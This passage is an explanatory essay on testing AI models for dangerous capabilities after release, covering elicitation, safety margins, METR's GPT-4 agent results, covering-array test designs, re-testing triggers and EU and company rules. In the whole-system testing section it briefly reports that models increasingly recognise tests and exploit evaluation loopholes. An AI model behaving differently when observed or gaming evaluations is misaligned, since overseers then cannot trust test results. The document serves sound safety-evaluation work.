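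The two camps disagree partly about how much a fixed set of weights can improve after release. Researchers could measure this by running an old model with each year's best methods. A claim of safety about the old model fails if these methods lift it over a dangerous level, even if they account for only a small part of the progress in AI. A new model may improve on the old one by far more than these methods do, but it will have its own tests, so comparing the two gains would not show whether the claim about the old model holds.

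Researchers also disagree about whether developers try hard enough to elicit their models' full capabilities. Developers have the means to do this better than outsiders, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they lack the incentive. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. For example, METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on what OpenAI told it about OpenAI's own elicitation and the model's expected capabilities. A useful check would be to give an independent team the same access and budget as the developer's own testers and compare the two teams' scores.

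For any particular harm, it also matters whether a model can overcome the main obstacle. Current models can already write a good phishing email, so capability tests offer no protection against phishing and other defences are needed. Breaking into a well-defended network may depend on skills that models have only recently begun to acquire, so a low score is much more informative. Biology is harder to judge. A high score on written questions is a serious warning if AI can guide a novice through the laboratory work, but the danger may be small if the main obstacles are getting and handling materials and AI can't help with either. Trials in which novices attempt the laboratory work with and without a model could help distinguish these cases, but they would have to include the tools that novices will have in practice.

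## Safety margins, whole-system tests and re-testing after release

Even a trial that gives novices every tool on the market can't include tools that don't exist yet. A developer can allow for these by taking precautions at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. The gap between the two scores, called the safety margin, should be at least as large as the improvement people are likely to make to the model before the next test, so the developer has to estimate that improvement.

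### Measuring additions in training compute

Additions help with different tasks, and a gain of five points may mean a lot on one benchmark and little on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the addition. In principle, one measures it in four steps:

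1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing C, and record its score.
2. Give a model trained in the same way the addition, and record the new score.
3. Estimate the amount C′ that a model without the addition would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to that. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger model without tools, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations:

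(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21

The gain on these tests was more than twentyfold. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times as much compute. It did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some enhancements cost nothing extra to run, while others made each answer about 100 times as expensive.

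Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with tools. Researchers who introduce a technique also tend to report the tests on which it does well. When fine-tuning on scientific papers was combined with taking a majority vote among several answers, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of about 6 on one maths benchmark and 1.2 million on another. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

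The 2023 survey covers models from that year and earlier, and there seems to be no similarly broad survey of 2026 models. The AI Security Institute's range of five to twenty times is probably the same estimate, since the figures closely match and the institute attributes its range only to "research".

To use such a figure as a margin, a developer has to convert it into points on a test. Suppose that on Fern's 200 written questions, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. A fivefold gain would add 7 points and a twentyfold gain 13. The threshold for precautions was 70%, so a fivefold margin would lower it to 63%, and the developer could still release Fern, which scored 58%, without precautions. A twentyfold margin would lower it to 57%, and Fern would need them. Both factors are well within the survey's range, so the developer can't use the survey to decide between them.

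In practice, developers may build in a safety margin simply by setting a low bar for passing a test. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A margin takes little effort to apply, but a wider one restricts more harmless models.

### How much was left to gain from GPT-4

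Davidson and colleagues mostly measured the gains from additions against models that had only completed pretraining. Developers now usually test models after much further training, so additions may improve them less. In March 2024, METR published measurements of how much GPT-4 improved from both further training and additions.

METR tested a series of agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, web research and a little cybersecurity. A simple agent completed 5% of them with the raw version of GPT-4 and 30% with the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and call tools. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, calculated from the unrounded scores.

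METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The final agent completed 38% of the tasks, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be between about zero and 16 points.

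These results can be translated, very roughly, into compute-equivalent gains. OpenAI's further training helped about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. The further training was therefore worth roughly a tenfold increase. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, METR's own changes were worth about a twofold increase:

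10^(8/26) ≈ 2

On these figures, a fivefold margin would have been ample for the GPT-4 that OpenAI sold but too small for the raw model. But METR expected "substantial headroom to remain" and says its own gain may understate what others could achieve, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, left out several obvious techniques, and used tasks that were not especially dangerous. OpenAI may have done less to prepare the model for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for improvement on those tasks.

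The other figure may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on the raw model and chose tasks where it expected this generation of agents to differ.

These measurements are now old, and later evidence only partly supports them. In the 2026 comparisons of complete coding scaffolds, replacing one scaffold with another often made little difference. But two memory settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, even though Sol was a thoroughly trained model.

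### Missing parts and several additions at once

A compute-equivalent gain makes sense only if more training could eventually produce the same improvement as the addition. Davidson and colleagues accept that it has no meaning when a model cannot do the task at all without the addition. They describe an agent that used several copies of GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and then carried them out on a laboratory robot. No amount of training would let a model without hardware move a liquid from one tube to another. C′ therefore doesn't exist in this case, and the gain can't be calculated.

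A margin on a score fails for the same reason. Without an ordering account, Fern scores zero at restocking fertiliser, and a trigger low enough to catch a score of zero would catch every model. A margin on Fern's score for diagnosing diseases doesn't help either, because adding the account may not improve the diagnoses, even though it lets Fern order a delivery based on them.

Even when a part is merely weak, an ordinary margin may be too small. In the earlier five-step example, improving one step raised the success rate of the whole task from 4% to 77%. A developer that considered 50% dangerous would have had to act at 4%, a margin of 46 percentage points, to be safe against that one improvement.

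It is also unclear how large a margin should be when people make several additions. Multiplying the separate gains would quickly give enormous numbers, but Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several additions serve the same task. They found few studies that report both separate and combined results. The closest example in their survey is AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, whose developers added six techniques to a small model one after another. Its success rate went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps brought no improvement, while the fourth added almost 4 percentage points. Because each technique was added on top of the earlier ones, the figures don't show what the fourth would have added by itself.

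A developer can deal with a missing part more directly by supplying it during the test.

### Specifying a whole-system test

In a whole-system test, testers give the model everything it is likely to have in use and set it a complete task. For Fern, the task could be to run a simulated greenhouse for two weeks with no grower present. The result applies only to the system the testers built, so they have to record its components.

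They need to list the tools and what the system may do with them. An agent that can order anything up to £200 without a signature is a different system from one that needs approval for every purchase, even if both use the same account. Likewise, an agent that can only read the vent settings is a different system from one that can also change them.

The memory may start empty or as a copy of one that a customer's system has built up over a season. An empty memory is easier to reproduce, but it leaves out everything Fern would have learned by July.

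The budget covers text, time, money and attempts. METR allowed its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task, intended as at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Their success rate had levelled off by the time they reached that limit. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was in the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, a failure may only mean the testers stopped too early.

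The task needs a starting state, a definition of success and a rule about human help. For example, the testers have to decide in advance whether Fern still counts as running the greenhouse alone if a person restarts the pump once during the fortnight.

If Fern keeps the plants alive for two weeks in such a test, that is strong evidence that its separate skills can combine to do the job. A failure is weaker evidence that they can't, because the next customer may give Fern a better tool or a longer memory.

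These tests also take a lot of time and work. A two-week task takes much longer than a quiz, and testers have to build a convincing simulation of anything too dangerous to try for real. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model may behave differently in the simulated greenhouse than in a real one.

### What a failed run reveals

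A model's failure on a capability test is less reassuring if the cause is easy to fix. In 2024, METR published guidelines that sort failures on this basis, so that testers can estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work without doing all of that work themselves.

The testers first give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. They also give it the best scaffold available, which must at a minimum let it reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. They improve this system on one set of tasks and measure it on another, so that they don't fit it to the test. Then they read the failed runs and sort the failures into three groups.

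A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Fern might refuse to adjust a vent on the grounds that language models can't operate machinery, or a bug might cut off the end of its instructions. Testers should fix the cause and run the task again, correct the failure by hand and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

A real failure has no obvious fix. If Fern repeatedly mistakes mildew for dust, testers should try to reduce this mistake on the practice tasks, but if Fern still makes it in the final test, they should count it as a failure.

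The third group is trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. Fern might check every reading so carefully that it uses up its budget. Checking less would help here but might ruin a task in which one wrong reading kills the plants. Testers can either repair these failures as they would spurious ones, or try to fix the most important kinds on the practice tasks and count the failures that remain.

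The boundary between the groups moves over time. In 2024, METR counted it as a real failure when a model couldn't fit everything it needed to know for a long task into its context window. By 2026, compaction and retained reasoning were ordinary settings in OpenAI's products, and they mostly solved a problem of this kind on ARC-AGI-3. METR also counted missing facts about a particular task as a real failure, although retrieval can sometimes supply them. A 2024 test that left such failures in place would have been fair to the model at the time, but it would have been a poor guide to what people could do with the same weights two years later.

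Testers interested in later additions could therefore go further than METR and repair real failures too. Suppose Fern fails on day three because it can't order fertiliser. A tester places the order by hand and lets the run continue. If Fern then completes the fortnight, it is one addition away from running the greenhouse, whereas a system that needs forty such repairs is much further from doing so. The developer would learn more from this than from a recorded failure, and the method would work for parts that are missing entirely. But counting repairs treats them all as equal, and an ordering account is much easier to add than the ability to spot mildew reliably.

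Testers have a lot of discretion in deciding which failures to forgive, and a developer has an interest in classifying failures as real. METR recommends that a third party read the records of the runs and check the classification. It also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat their score, and someone would compare the projected performance with what the model achieved in use.

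METR describes all of this as informed guesswork. When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

### Covering ten additions in six runs

A developer rarely knows which additions its customers will combine. Ten additions that can each be on or off allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. If a test needs 20 runs per configuration to give a usable estimate of the success rate, testing them all takes 20,480 runs.

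Software engineers use combinatorial testing when a system has too many possible configurations to test each one. The method is based on the idea that most faults depend on only a few settings, so testers can choose a small set of configurations, called a covering array, that includes every combination of any two settings, or any three. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that has to work with different operating systems, browsers, network protocols, processors and databases. There are 72 possible platforms, but ten tests cover every pair of components.

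*Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) gives the formula for the smallest number of configurations that covers all pairs of additions when each addition is either on or off. For k additions, it is the smallest N for which k is no larger than the number of ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ things from N − 1, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Five configurations are enough for four additions, because there are four ways to choose three things from four. Six are enough for ten, because there are ten ways to choose three things from five.

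The formula also suggests how to build the array. Leave everything off in the first configuration, then switch each addition on in a different set of three of the other five. Suppose Fern's ten possible additions are a disease archive (A), an ordering account (B), season-long notes (C), a second copy that checks decisions (D), a ten-minute schedule (E), a veteran grower's instructions (F), training on greenhouse logs (G), a larger budget (H), a web browser (I) and control of the vents (J):

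| Configuration | Additions switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Any two additions appear together in at least one configuration, and each appears without the other in at least one. All additions are off in the first configuration. Running each of the six configurations 20 times takes 120 runs.

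But Fern may need the archive, the ordering account and the vents to run a greenhouse alone, and this array never turns on A, B and J together. It omits 30 of the 120 possible sets of three additions. Kuhn and colleagues show an array of 13 configurations that covers every combination of any three of ten settings. Testing those 13 would take 260 runs, still only a little over 1% of the full number. The number of tests needed also rises slowly as the list of additions grows. For 34 on-off settings, which allow about 17 billion configurations, 33 tests cover all combinations of three.

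Developers should include a configuration with all ten additions switched on. In Spera's model of joint conditions, that test alone would reveal any danger, because removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. Real additions can interfere with one another, however. One agent, for example, did better after its owner cut its tools from 15 to 2. Testing smaller configurations as well can catch a danger that the full set hides, and it helps testers find out which additions are responsible.

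### How many factors a failure involves

Whether testing pairs or triples of factors is enough depends on how many factors real failures involve. NIST began studying this in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues list results for medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Depending on the software, one or two factors accounted for 53% to 97% of the failures, and three or fewer for 74% to 99%. No failure involved more than six factors. Among 3,045 reported denial-of-service weaknesses, 93% depended on a single factor and none on more than three.

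Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, which is too many for critical systems. They describe the evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive. The researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance system. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but adds that even this can't guarantee finding every defect.

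These figures may not apply to AI systems. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that software failures involve few factors because the decision points in programs do. In 7,685 decision points from aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on one or two. A language model doesn't consist of decision points that a programmer wrote, so the most natural explanation for why failures involve few factors doesn't apply to it. NIST makes a similar observation about neural networks in self-driving machines, whose behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data, to explain why standard measures of code coverage don't suit them.

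Dangerous-capability testing also differs from software testing in what counts as a failure. One bad interaction is enough to make a program fail, whereas testers of dangerous capabilities are looking for a system that succeeds at something harmful, and success on a long task may require many parts to work at once. If a harm requires a browser, a memory, a laboratory account, special training and a persistent scaffold, it involves five factors, and no array of pairs or triples is designed to find it. These testers do avoid one common difficulty of software testing, working out the correct result for every combination of inputs, because they only have to decide whether the system achieved the harmful outcome.

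A covering array's guarantee also applies only to the factors that someone chose. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that dividing the same changes into different factors produces different arrays and guarantees. Fern's array treats "memory on" as one setting, although the memory might hold notes from a greenhouse where the vents stuck or from one where they didn't. Splitting memory into length and content would make the test more informative but require more configurations.

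Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to neural networks, mostly to generate varied inputs such as images with both fog and blur. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this work has focused on covering combinations, not on predicting how they affect a model's behaviour. *M$^3$-Test* cites a finding that tests which activate more of a network's neurons don't necessarily find more defects, so it judges a set of tests by the failures they uncover. A developer could judge the six-run array the same way, by testing all 1,024 configurations of additions once on a small, cheap model and checking which dangerous ones the array would have missed. The results would begin to provide the kind of data for AI systems that NIST has for ordinary software.

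### When to test again

Because methods keep improving after release, a developer also has to decide what should prompt it to test a model again.

A new tool is the easiest trigger for re-testing to apply when the developer adds the tool, because the developer knows the launch date in advance. The developer may not hear about a tool that a customer connects. A new kind of memory is a similar trigger, but existing memories also change with use, so a developer might re-test with memories that have reached a certain age. A new fine-tuning method matters most for open-weight models and for hosted models that customers can train. Anyone can follow the research literature, but deciding which of the many published methods to test takes judgment.

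Elapsed time is the crudest trigger for re-testing, but it accounts for gradual changes that the other triggers miss. Twenty small improvements to prompts and scaffolds may each be too minor to justify a review but matter together. A fixed date also gives a developer less discretion to decide that nothing important has happened.

The longer a developer waits between tests, the larger the safety margin it needs. Suppose that every six months, additions improve an existing model as much as doubling its training compute would. A fivefold margin would then last about 14 months and a twentyfold margin about 26. A developer that tests every six months would need only a twofold margin. The rate of improvement here is invented. Davidson and colleagues list measuring the real rate as a task for future research, and the AI Security Institute hopes elicitation experiments can help forecast it.

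The developer of a hosted model can respond to a bad result by removing a tool, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Davidson and colleagues argue that a developer that monitors how customers use its model, and can stop a risky enhancement, may need a smaller safety margin and less exhaustive testing before release. But the monitoring they discuss is of requests and replies, which reveal only part of a customer's system.

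With open weights, a new test is still useful for warning governments, hosting sites and people who defend against attacks, and for deciding on the next release. But the developer can't recall downloaded copies, so the margin has to last as long as anyone might use the model. At the invented rate above, five years of additions would equal about a thousandfold increase in training compute. Returns would probably diminish long before then, but the developer has to judge this correctly by the day of release. OpenAI tried to fine-tune gpt-oss into a dangerous model before publishing it, which applied in advance some of the additions the margin has to cover.

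### What the rules require

Bengio and colleagues find that most measures for managing AI risks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. The most detailed public rules on additions such as scaffolds and tools are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

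The code covers all three precautions. Signatories must test a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use, and try as hard to bring out its abilities as realistic attackers would. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test. They must also update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use, or if people begin to build it into other systems in a materially different way. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

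These duties fall on the model's provider. The Commission extends them to anyone who significantly modifies a model, and under its guidelines of July 2025 the main sign of a significant modification is the use of more than a third of the original training compute. This is a very high bar compared with the enhancements in the 2023 survey. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning in the survey took about 10% of the original compute, and Toolformer used 0.1% to match the gain from a twentyfold increase in training compute on some tests. Adding a scaffold, a tool or a memory takes no training compute. So a firm could greatly increase what a model can do without becoming its provider, and the duty to reassess the model would stay with a developer that might not know about the change. The threshold does spare thousands of small firms from rules meant for large developers. Davidson and colleagues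 warned in 2023 that rules based on large training runs would not catch enhancements that take little compute.

The companies' frameworks differ mainly in what prompts a new assessment. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on particular events, such as the release of a model's weights, and on the company's own judgment of whether its earlier report still applies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied throughout 2025, called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. The second condition is based on elapsed time and applies even if no single change seems important.

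The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on a safety margin. The company set alert thresholds intended to warn it before a model reached a critical capability level, and it tried to test models with the kind of scaffolding people were likely to build. If progress made the margin look too small, the company could test more often or adjust the thresholds.

None of the three company documents made a customer's new scaffold a trigger for re-testing on its own. The EU code comes closest. It can require an updated report after a material change in how people build a model into other systems, but only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the change undermines its earlier assessment. The developer is most likely to have such grounds when the model runs on its own servers. If people download the model, the developer may first learn of the change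 from a published paper or an attack.
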